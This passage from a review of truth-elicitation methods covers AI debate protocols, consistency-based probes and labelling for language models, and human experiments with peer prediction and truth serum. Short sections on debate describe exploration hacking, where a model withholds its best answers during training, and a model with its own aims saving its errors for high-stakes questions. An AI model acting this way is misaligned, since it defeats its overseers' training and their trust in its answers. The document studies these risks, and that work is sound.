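Chen, Li and Xun also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler game for the same class of stable arguments, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates ρ, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in the sub-claims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and they continue with that one until the judge can check what is left.

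Bob can catch a false answer by picking claims at random, without any idea of where the flaw is. If Alice says that 60 of 90 studies support the drug when there is no majority, at least 15 of those 60 claims are false, so a random pick from the 60 finds a false one at least a quarter of the time. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρ per round, or 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, he catches a false answer at least once in 64 debates on average. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is false, and repeating the debate 300 times would expose a false answer with a probability of about 99%. By comparison, if each claim had 90 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 729,000 final claims.

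This game also guarantees that the method works for each individual question rather than on average, and that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect the new game to be easier to train because neither side has to adapt to the other. Liu and Chen's peer-scoring method has a similar advantage over those that only make honesty an equilibrium.

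Li and colleagues also proved that the number of checks cannot be reduced much further. If Bob and the judge can learn about the final claims only by asking for human judgements, they need a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ to find a flaw reliably. When adding 1,024 numbers, for example, a total is right only if both halves are right, so ρ is 2, and over ten rounds ρᵈ is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If Bob chose halves at random, he would find a single false number once in 1,024 attempts on average, which is no less work than reading the list. The judge avoided this work in the original debate only because Bob had read the whole list himself.

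### From winning the game to an honest model

A theorem about the best strategy in a game does not show that a trained model will follow that strategy. UK AISI's alignment team lists four claims that a developer would have to defend: that training has taught the models to play well, that the game rewards correct answers when the models play well, that their behaviour stays similar after training, and that being right most of the time is safe enough.

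The theorems mainly concern the second claim. On the first, Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that models trained against each other will settle on the best strategy. They describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a version that has started lying again. UK AISI also worries about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids giving its best answers during training so that training never reinforces them. Prover-estimator debate also requires Bob to keep up with every change in Alice's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

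Whether the game rewards correct answers depends on the judge. The 2023 theorem allows ratings to vary from person to person, but its proof treats the average rating as correct. If most people misjudge a certain kind of claim, a debater can win by steering the debate towards it. Irving and colleagues note that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Their proposed remedies include majority votes and training for judges.

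Random mistakes matter too. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true final claims, an honest Alice would lose about three of the 300 debates about the drug, so a single loss would no longer prove her wrong. For systematic errors, Geoffrey Irving suggests assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, an approach UK AISI is pursuing. The debate's result would then be "uncertain" whenever errors on that share could change the outcome. No one has yet proved that a protocol can do this.

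The third claim concerns how the model behaves when it meets questions unlike those it trained on, often without an opponent or a judge. UK AISI proposes to keep training the model while people use it, but says this is not enough where one dishonest answer could do serious harm. The same difficulty affects the fourth claim. A guarantee that a model is right 99.9% of the time is reassuring if its errors fall at random, but a capable model with aims of its own might save them for the questions where they matter most.

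Even if all four claims hold, they establish correctness, whereas the peer-prediction theorems are about honesty. A model could honestly give its best guess on a question that the debaters cannot settle, such as how many people pandemics will kill next century, but the debate theorems guarantee nothing about its answer. UK AISI's list of open problems includes a formal definition of honesty that would cover such guesses.

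## What a consistency objective can and cannot identify

Debate needs a judge who can settle at least one small step correctly, but consistency-based training uses no judge. It scores a model's answers only against one another, so a developer could apply it even to the mask mandate. However, false answers can also agree with one another.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers use the word for at least three properties.

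- Coherent probabilities obey the laws of probability. A model that sees a 30% chance that a mask mandate would have kept deaths below 300,000 must see a 70% chance that it would not have.
- Mutually predictable labels let someone who sees all the labels but one guess the missing one. The labels might mark each of a thousand claims as true or false.
- Stable answers stay the same when a user rewords the question or adds an irrelevant detail.

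Training a model to give stable answers makes its behaviour more regular, but it isn't a way to find the truth, because a model that repeats the same popular myth however anyone words the question is perfectly stable. Coherent probabilities are mainly a necessary condition for accuracy. Two methods do use consistency to look for the truth: contrast-consistent search, which starts from a law of probability, and internal coherence maximisation, which relies mostly on mutual predictability.

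### Betting against an incoherent forecaster

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to Donald Trump being elected and 0.7 to someone else being elected. Suppose these are the prices at which the model buys two contracts, each paying $1 if its outcome happens. A bettor who sells the model both contracts collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whoever wins.

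A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution fits them all. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore measures incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which can be calculated without knowing any outcome. For this pair of forecasts the profit is $0.10, and each forecast has to move by the same amount, 0.10, to make the pair coherent at 0.4 and 0.6.

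This correction improves the forecasts whether Trump wins or loses. The sum of the two quadratic penalties falls from 0.74 to 0.72 if he wins, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if he loses. But the gain is small, and forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 0.1 and 0.9, would be just as coherent. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent too.

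### Contrast-consistent search

A model trained on human writing may repeat human errors even if it contains better information. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) therefore looks for the truth in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

The method gives the model each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and then by "No". Without changing the language model, it then trains a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. Before training, it subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot just detect the last word.

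Let p⁺ be the probe's probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its probability for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that, so the second term penalises it by 0.25.

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No". The numbers add up to 1, so the first term is zero. The second term is the smaller number squared, so the loss is 0.1² = 0.01. Swapping the two numbers changes neither term. A probe that gets every question right therefore has the same loss as one that swaps the numbers on every question and gets them all wrong.

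Burns and colleagues acknowledge this. In their tests, they scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate, which takes one bit from the answer key. They also suggest a way to choose the reading without the answer key. If the probe puts two claims on opposite sides, one is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" makes a false claim. The side where the probe puts this joint claim is then the false side, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

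### Features other than truth

The swap also leaves the loss unchanged when applied to a single question, so 1,000 questions can be answered in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways with the same loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, some probe tracks it and has the lowest possible loss.

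Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". One probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" after "banana", and does the reverse after "shed". Its loss is zero, lower than the truthful probe's 0.01.

The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, or even that the simple formula used for the probe can express it. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in this way, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that training finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. In their experiments, this was sometimes an inserted word or the opinion of a fictional character called Alice.

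Adding more laws of logic, such as the rule about "and", would probably exclude "banana" and "shed", but it would not exclude the beliefs of a consistent person who is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and superstitions, because this helps predict what people write online. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be few enough such features to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, and I think they are right to, because a developer who could recognise the correct entry on hard questions would hardly need the probe.

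### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for a set of labels instead of a probe. It gives each set the score

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

Here P is the probability that a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text, assigns to label yᵢ on claim xᵢ, given the other claims and their labels. Simple rules define the contradictions; for example, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be right. The number α weights predictability against contradictions.

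Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | Sum of logs | Contradictory pairs |
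|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 90% | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, false, true, false | 80% | −0.89 | 0 |
| False, true, true, false | 50% | −2.77 | 0 |
| True, true, true, true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 |

Labeling everything true gives the most predictable labels, so only the penalty for contradictions can rule out that labeling. The second row swaps every label in the first row. It scores lower because the model has learned from human text what "harmless" usually means.

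Real sets contain thousands of claims, far too many to try every labelling, so the algorithm builds one step by step. It usually starts with eight random labels, but suppose that here it starts with one, labelling claim 1 "true". It then draws claim 2, since it favours claims with a logical link to those already labelled. If the model also gives "true" the higher probability for claim 2, the two labels contradict each other. The algorithm compares the consistent ways of labelling the pair and chooses the one with the best score, which labels claim 1 "false" and claim 2 "true". When it draws claim 4, the model predicts "true" from the labels so far, and the algorithm then labels claim 3 "false".

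The algorithm keeps every change that raises the score. It also keeps some that lower it, so that it does not get stuck with an early mistake. At first, a change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept. Later, when a setting called the temperature has fallen from 10 to 1, the chance is below 1%. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

Repairing contradictions matters more than one would expect from the formula. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, and at that weight the all-true labelling would have the best score in the table. They report that maximising the score alone left many contradictions.

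The method can find only concepts that are already natural to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues show this with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, which the search could not discover. A natural concept also may not be the one the developer wants. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) names prominent features other than truth as a challenge for such methods.

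### Coherence as regularisation

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a complete set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under some prior, usually a pretrained model. For the closely related internal coherence score, the model predicts each label from all the others, instead of only from the earlier ones.

In one example, a model must say which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. The prior gives a 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. For burgers alone, mustard has a 35% probability and mayonnaise only 30%. A model that answers each question separately would therefore not choose mayonnaise, although mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair.

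A probable set of answers also has a short description, because each halving of the probability adds one bit. Preferring short descriptions is a standard form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a model does not just memorise its examples. Suppose a developer knows the correct answers to N questions drawn at random, and a set of answers takes L bits to describe. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, its accuracy on all the questions differs from its accuracy on those N by at most

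√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If L is 100 and δ is 5%, the difference is at most 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000. With no known answers, the formula gives no guarantee.

Their main theorem is that a worst-case lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest approximation available, since it has learned from the most data. They also warn that the method with the highest lower bound need not be the best in practice, and they have not compared theirs directly with other forms of regularisation.

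The theorem assumes some known answers, but internal coherence maximisation uses none. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues only conjecture that maximising coherence alone can achieve the same result, if the prior has already learned from correct answers and the number of unlabelled questions is right. They call the whole pipeline semi-supervised, meaning that it learns from both labelled and unlabelled examples, because the pretrained model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it correct.

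The correct answers must therefore be more coherent under the prior than a typical set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise, as Qiu, Ismail and colleagues accept, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. It is hard to know whether this condition holds for the death toll under a mandate that was never imposed, because nobody has written down the correct answer.

They also describe debate as an exact case of coherence optimisation. In their version, two sides keep rewriting their arguments in reply to each other and no judge picks a winner, so the result does not cover the game that Irving and colleagues proposed.

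### Coherent falsehoods and peer-prediction equilibria

Several of these failures resemble those of peer prediction. A probe that calls every claim true is like the uninformative equilibrium in which every buyer says "yes". The swapped probe is like the buyers who all say the opposite of what they experienced. In both of these cases, a single bit of outside information is enough to tell whether the answers are reversed. A probe that follows the words "banana" and "shed" is like the buyers who answered according to the first letter of a product's name.

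The analogy with peer prediction breaks down over why agreement should count as evidence. Each buyer in peer prediction has tried the product herself, so if the buyers' errors are independent, their agreement is evidence about the product. In a consistency search, a single model produces all the labels, and one mistake in its training data can affect thousands of them. The search also has no players who could gain by deviating, so no theorem about equilibria applies. A false labelling survives because the search has found nothing with a better score.

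Unlike peer-prediction formulas such as Bayesian truth serum, which treat all labels alike, a pretrained model has learned what "true" and "harmless" mean, so it can favour the correct assignment of labels over the reversed one. That knowledge comes from human text, so it is least reliable where people have been confidently wrong.

### Checking only some of the questions

A developer can test only a limited number of questions for consistency. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall slightly, a 38% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 82% chance that it would do one or the other. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, but all three together are not.

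Larger checks can fail in the same way. Suppose a model predicts that each ticket in a 100-ticket lottery will lose, but also that one ticket will win. Any 100 of these 101 statements could be true together, so only a check of all 101 reveals the contradiction.

Logic alone therefore cannot guarantee that answers consistent within small groups of questions are consistent across all the questions. AISI lists it as an open question whether they are in practice. The results of Paleka and colleagues are discouraging, since adjusting a model's forecasts to pass some consistency checks did not help it pass others. For short problems, the related questions are often obvious, such as the claim's negation. In general, though, AISI notes that the model has to discover for itself which other questions bear on an answer, and suggests that adversarial games between models might help.

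## Experiments with people whose answers could be checked

The theorems describe ideal reasoners, and people may behave differently. To test this, researchers ask questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn. They score people without using those answers, then compare the reports with the truth. A good experiment also includes a group that earns a flat fee. Lehmann argues that a scoring method should be expected to outperform the flat fee, rather than payment for accuracy.

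Some of these experiments test honesty and others test accuracy. An experimenter who secretly gives someone a piece of candy knows what an honest report of it would be. One who asks for a forecast of next month's oil price can later find out how wrong the forecast was, but not whether the forecaster believed it.

### Reciprocal scoring against real outcomes

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked participants to forecast what ten quantities would be at the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Participants gave five values for each quantity, one that they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below, and others for 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. Using criteria fixed in advance, the researchers excluded 195 people who failed attention checks, rushed or gave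 impossible answers, which left 1,284.

Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. Everyone earned $5, and five people in each group could win another $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, as measured by squared error (Brier scoring). In the second, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier forecasting tournament. In the third, the winners were chosen at random.

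The table shows errors, so lower numbers are better. They are scaled so that the third group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasters raise its average.

| Group | People | Median error, 50% forecasts only | Median error, all five forecasts | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
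| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| No accuracy reward | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, which uses only the 50% forecasts, reciprocal scoring did clearly better than no accuracy reward (p = 0.001) and about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40). On the secondary measure, which uses all five forecasts, Brier scoring did better than reciprocal scoring (p = 0.03). If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time.

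The main result does not prove that the two methods are equally good. If we compare average errors instead of medians, the 95% interval for reciprocal scoring's disadvantage runs from about −0.07 to 0.19. The upper end is about as large as Brier scoring's whole advantage over the group with no accuracy reward, which was 0.18.

A bigger limitation is that participants were not predicting one another. Lehmann points out that they may have expected the superforecasters to be much closer to the truth than they were, which would have given them a good reason to report what they believed. The superforecasters could also win prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. The experiment therefore could not test whether two groups predicting each other would settle on zero together, or drift towards an estimate they all shared at the start. It does show that ordinary people will work about as hard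 to match an expert panel as to match reality. But nobody could reward the panel for accuracy on a question about the next century.

The evidence on self-resolving markets has a similar weakness. Few participants in Ahlstrom-Vij's experiment passed a comprehension check, so Lehmann suspects they may have traded as if the market would settle on the real answer. In a smaller experiment with 78 people (Slamka and colleagues, 2012), three kinds of self-resolving market were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. But on yes-or-no questions, none of the three did better than chance, so the traders may have had little information to reveal.

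### Players who learned to agree

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat* (2014), ran the first controlled experiment on whether people reach the truthful equilibrium of a peer-prediction scheme. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The house is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the candies are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks what each child got and pays according to how the claims compare. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy.

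In all, 1,988 people played 861 games. In the four versions with peer prediction, players stayed in the same group of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. The researchers knew which candy each player had received, so they could estimate whether a player was being honest, always making the same claim, or mixing these two strategies.

In the first version, a player earned $1.50 if she and a randomly chosen peer both claimed M&M's, $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and $0.30 or $0.10 if they disagreed. Honesty was an equilibrium and paid $0.91 on average. By the end, about 46% of the groups had settled on claiming M&M's whatever they received, and about 5% had settled on honesty. In the second version, both kinds of match paid $1.50, and 36% of the groups settled on always claiming gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Fewer than 4%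 settled on honesty.

The other two versions used groups of four and made simple collusion less attractive. In one, players who all made the same claim got $0.15 each, while honest groups could expect $0.50. Players mostly avoided unanimous claims, but no group in either version settled on honesty. Many players seemed to answer almost at random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand. So making honesty pay more than the obvious way of colluding was not enough to make people honest.

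Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest in every round, compared with 15% to 20% of players in the first, third and fourth versions.

This comparison favours the flat fee, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Players only had to report a candy they could see, so honesty took no effort, and those in groups could coordinate over many rounds with the same partners. The result is therefore most worrying for standing panels, as Hanson's objection would suggest. Lehmann cites a 2016 classroom trial where a later peer-scoring scheme slightly but significantly improved students' grading of one another.

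### Daily peer scores for forecasters

A forecaster normally gets no score until the event happens. In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) tested whether daily peer scores would keep people working in the meantime. For one week, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast 18 events, such as whether bitcoin would trade above $6,500 on the final Saturday.

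One group of 207 workers was paid at the end by Brier score. A second group, of 220, received daily payments under the correlated agreement mechanism, which rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions. A third group, of 226, received half its expected pay from each method. The remaining 238 workers were paid by Brier score and also learned each day which quarter of the peer-score ranking they were in. The researchers set the payments so that each group would earn the same on average.

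Workers who received daily peer payments updated their forecasts more often and changed them more than those paid only by Brier score. But the most accurate combined forecasts generally came from the two groups whose pay depended only on the real outcomes.

Mandal and colleagues nevertheless expect the daily rankings to improve accuracy over longer periods, because the rankings made the most active workers update their forecasts more. But the rankings made workers as a whole return to the site less often. Lehmann calls the inference about accuracy dubious and notes that the average forecaster in every group did worse than a random guesser. The experiment had no flat-fee group, so it cannot show whether peer payments are better than a flat fee.

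### Recognising things that do not exist

The best-known experiments on Bayesian truth serum use invented words and names. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which items on a list they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was either lying or mistaken. Participants also predicted how many others would recognise each item.

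The first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. In the truth-serum groups, the top-scoring third won $25 each. In the other groups, a randomly chosen third won the same amount. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, a direct reward for lying. The second experiment had 117 participants and 60 items. It paid people in proportion to their truth-serum score on each item, showed them the payment straight away, and raised the reward for claiming recognition to 25 cents.

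| Share of items people claimed to recognise | No truth serum | No truth serum, paid per claim | Truth serum | Truth serum, paid per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, fake items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| Second experiment, fake items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |

Truth serum removed almost all of the extra lying caused by paying people per claim, and people under it claimed to recognise real items almost as often as the group with no reward for lying. In another experiment with 70 people and 15 cents per claim, participants who signed an oath to tell the truth still claimed to recognise 52% of the fakes, while participants under truth serum claimed to recognise 21%.

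The method also worked on a question about donations. When a majority vote would really decide whether to give $4 of each participant's money to an arts agency, 44% voted in favour, compared with 76% when the vote was hypothetical. Truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure to 47%. However, Lehmann reports that the method worked less well in a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), where 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. Truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

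The scores also show why the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium. Among people who expected truth-serum payments, claiming to recognise a fake usually lowered the score. But when Weaver and Prelec applied the formula to the group that was paid 10 cents per claim, with no truth serum, claiming to recognise a fake scored higher on average than admitting ignorance, because so many people lied that the lie was surprisingly common.

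Even with truth serum, 54% of people in the second experiment claimed to know the fake grammatical term "interjunction", and 43% claimed to know a nonexistent third *Sister Act* film. Weaver and Prelec think that many of them sincerely confused these with "interjection" and the two real films. If so, their wrong answers were honest, and rewarding honesty would not have corrected them.

### The formula or the instruction

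Participants in most of these experiments never learned how the score worked. Weaver and Prelec told their participants that an MIT professor had invented "Truth Scoring", that *Science* had published it, and that truthful answers would probably earn them the most. People who believed this had a reason to be honest no matter which formula the researchers used. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and concludes that it reliably makes reports more accurate, but that most experiments on truth serum have tested the announcement rather than the formula.

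In the first experiment in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017), people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported tails on 43% of flips. Another 1,822 people were told that an algorithm for detecting truth-telling would score them and that the top third would earn a 50-cent bonus. They reported tails on 47% of flips. Honest reports would have averaged 50%, so the announcement and the bonus together removed more than half of the shortfall in tails.

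The theorem cannot easily explain this improvement. It assumes that each person's signal is informative about other people's, but one person's coin flip reveals nothing about anyone else's. The threat of being caught is a more natural explanation.

In the second experiment, about 3,000 people rolled dice and earned more for higher numbers. One group heard only the announcement, while another also saw the current truth-serum score next to each possible answer. Both groups reported more honestly than the control group. Seeing the scores made no significant difference to the individual rolls people reported, but it did to the totals of each person's five rolls. Most of the effect therefore came from the announcement and the bonus.

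The best evidence for the formula itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec told participants nothing about honesty and showed them only how much each answer had earned or lost them, based on scores from the earlier experiment. Participants claimed to recognise 19% of the fakes overall, and fewer as the survey went on. In the last quarter, they claimed fewer than the earlier control group, and about as few as people who had heard the announcement. This suggests that people can learn from the payments alone. But the experiment had only 27 participants, and they responded to fixed payments derived from other people's mostly honest answers rather than playing the full game.

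Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the method's other parts. An earlier study had found that truth serum changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as torture and free will. The pair repeated that study with 706 people in four groups. One group received the full treatment, one could win a bonus for "quality" with no mention of honesty, one predicted other people's answers as well as giving its own, and one had neither the bonus nor the prediction task. The full-treatment group's answers did not differ significantly from the last group's on any of the seven questions. Four of the five other comparisons between groups showed differences on one or two questions, but these disappeared under alternative statistical tests.

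The study was designed to detect effects about as large as those in the original, so it could have missed smaller ones. Nobody knows the honest answers to these questions, so finding a difference would not have shown that the answers were more honest. People also had little reason to lie about free will. Truth serum had its largest effects where the researchers had paid people to lie, and it may have less dishonesty to correct elsewhere.

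Explaining the formula in full can backfire. *Belief Elicitation* tested a scoring rule that rewards honesty even among people who dislike risk. The researchers gave participants a probability and asked them to report it, so the honest answer was known. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of people consistently told the truth. They misreported a known number even though the rule made honesty best whatever others did, so people are unlikely to find the formula for truth serum any clearer.

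A simpler scheme may avoid this problem. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee on peer betting, in which an answer is in effect a bet on how many other people will give it. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was correct. They could draw marbles from the correct box as evidence, but had to do an extra, unpaid task for each draw. The researchers fully explained the payments and gave no hint that honesty was best.

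People with peer bets did more of these tasks than people with a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the real answer. Those who did more tasks also guessed better. Here the rule itself changed behaviour by making people work for their answers. That may also explain why the flat fee did so well in the candy game, where there was nothing to find out. But the evidence is still thin. In a second study, peer betting made people rate their own understanding of the task lower, and in a separate experiment, a closely related scheme did not make reports more truthful.

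### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

Researchers can also use people's predictions of each other's answers to choose an answer after everyone has replied. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule is meant to find the truth when most honest people are wrong. It gives nobody a reason to be honest, because it does not reward anyone.

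For example, most people say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. They expect nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who know that the capital is Harrisburg usually expect others to get it wrong. "Yes" is therefore less popular than predicted, so the rule picks "no". Most people also say "yes", correctly, when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. This time "yes" is more popular than predicted, so the rule agrees with the majority.

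Asking people how confident they are would not always distinguish such cases. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions that have opposite correct answers, but on which ideal reasoners vote in the same proportions and with the same confidence.

| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
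| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Across 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted nearly even splits. On the 290 items where people also stated their confidence, the rule made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

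Later results were weaker. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) reproduced the original findings, but that in their own study the rule was not significantly better than majority voting or confidence weighting. In three studies by Rutchick and colleagues (2020), it did little better than simpler methods. The respondents in those studies were barely more accurate than chance, so there was little knowledge to extract with any rule.

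The rule therefore seems most useful when an informed minority knows that it is a minority. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. It also needs honest predictions, because someone who wants a particular answer to win could predict few votes for it, making its real share look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest using Bayesian truth serum to discourage this, but that brings back the problem of getting people to understand or trust the incentive.

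### Finding good forecasters in old data

Researchers have also applied peer scores to past forecasting tournaments whose outcomes are now known. In a 2021 study that Lehmann reviews, Wang and colleagues ranked forecasters by five such scores, without using the outcomes. One was Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring rule, which estimates how often peers are wrong and corrects for it. For each score, Wang's team then combined the forecasts of only the top 10% of forecasters.

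In many of the datasets, this was slightly more accurate than other ways of combining forecasts, including a demanding benchmark on data from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Surrogate scores therefore followed true accuracy closely enough to help find good forecasters. But all five scores worked about equally well, so the more elaborate correction in surrogate scores gave no clear advantage over simpler scores.

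Peer scores can also supplement a short track record. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) scored forecasters against outcomes on settled questions and against a combination of other people's forecasts on open ones. The combined measure predicted skill better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had been settled. In one of their two datasets, however, peer scores alone barely predicted accuracy, and Lehmann finds no explanation in the paper for why they predicted it so much better in the other.

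None of this shows that peer scores would make people honest. The forecasters in these tournaments expected to be judged against real outcomes, and Lehmann objects that they might have answered differently if their rewards had depended on one another's forecasts.

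## Uses with people where no answer could be checked

Researchers have also used these methods on the questions that motivated them, such as how many lives a policy would save or how many scientists break the rules. Such uses can show that a method is practical, that it changes people's answers, or that separate groups agree, but not that the answers are accurate. Lehmann therefore does not count these uses as evidence that the methods work.

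### Thirteen ways to reduce COVID-19 deaths

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. They recruited two teams of a dozen people who had excelled in earlier forecasting exercises. Each forecaster predicted the number of deaths as things stood, and then the number if the government immediately introduced one of eleven policies or one of two bundles of policies. Her bonus depended on how close she came to the other team's median. The forecasters worked alone for the first four days of the two-week exercise, and then shared their reasoning within their teams.

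Asking about immediate introduction avoids the main problem with conditional markets, where a mandate can signal that the pandemic is severe. Here the forecasters had to imagine the same pandemic with and without the policy. However, the baseline still allowed for the government adopting the policy later.

The table shows the results for 2020. The middle column gives the median reductions that Karger and colleagues report. The right-hand column gives the median baseline of 285,000 deaths minus the median forecast under each policy.

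| Policy | Median reduction in deaths | Difference between median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle (stay-at-home order, mask mandate, free masks) | 48,000 | 48,812 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle (closed schools, vaccine prize, contact tracing) | 20,000 | 30,000 |
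| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,746 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The short-term bundle ranks first in both calculations, and the stay-at-home order ranks second. The forecasters expected the bundle's parts to overlap, since in the first calculation the parts' separate effects add up to 64,750 lives saved, more than the bundle as a whole. The size of each effect is less certain than this ranking. A mask mandate would save about 21,000 or 30,000 lives, depending on the calculation, and the vaccine prize would save none or 15,000.

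The teams could not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 (identical rankings would give 1). This shows that the method can produce a stable answer, but it is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the forecasters were paid to agree and could all read the same epidemiological models and news stories.

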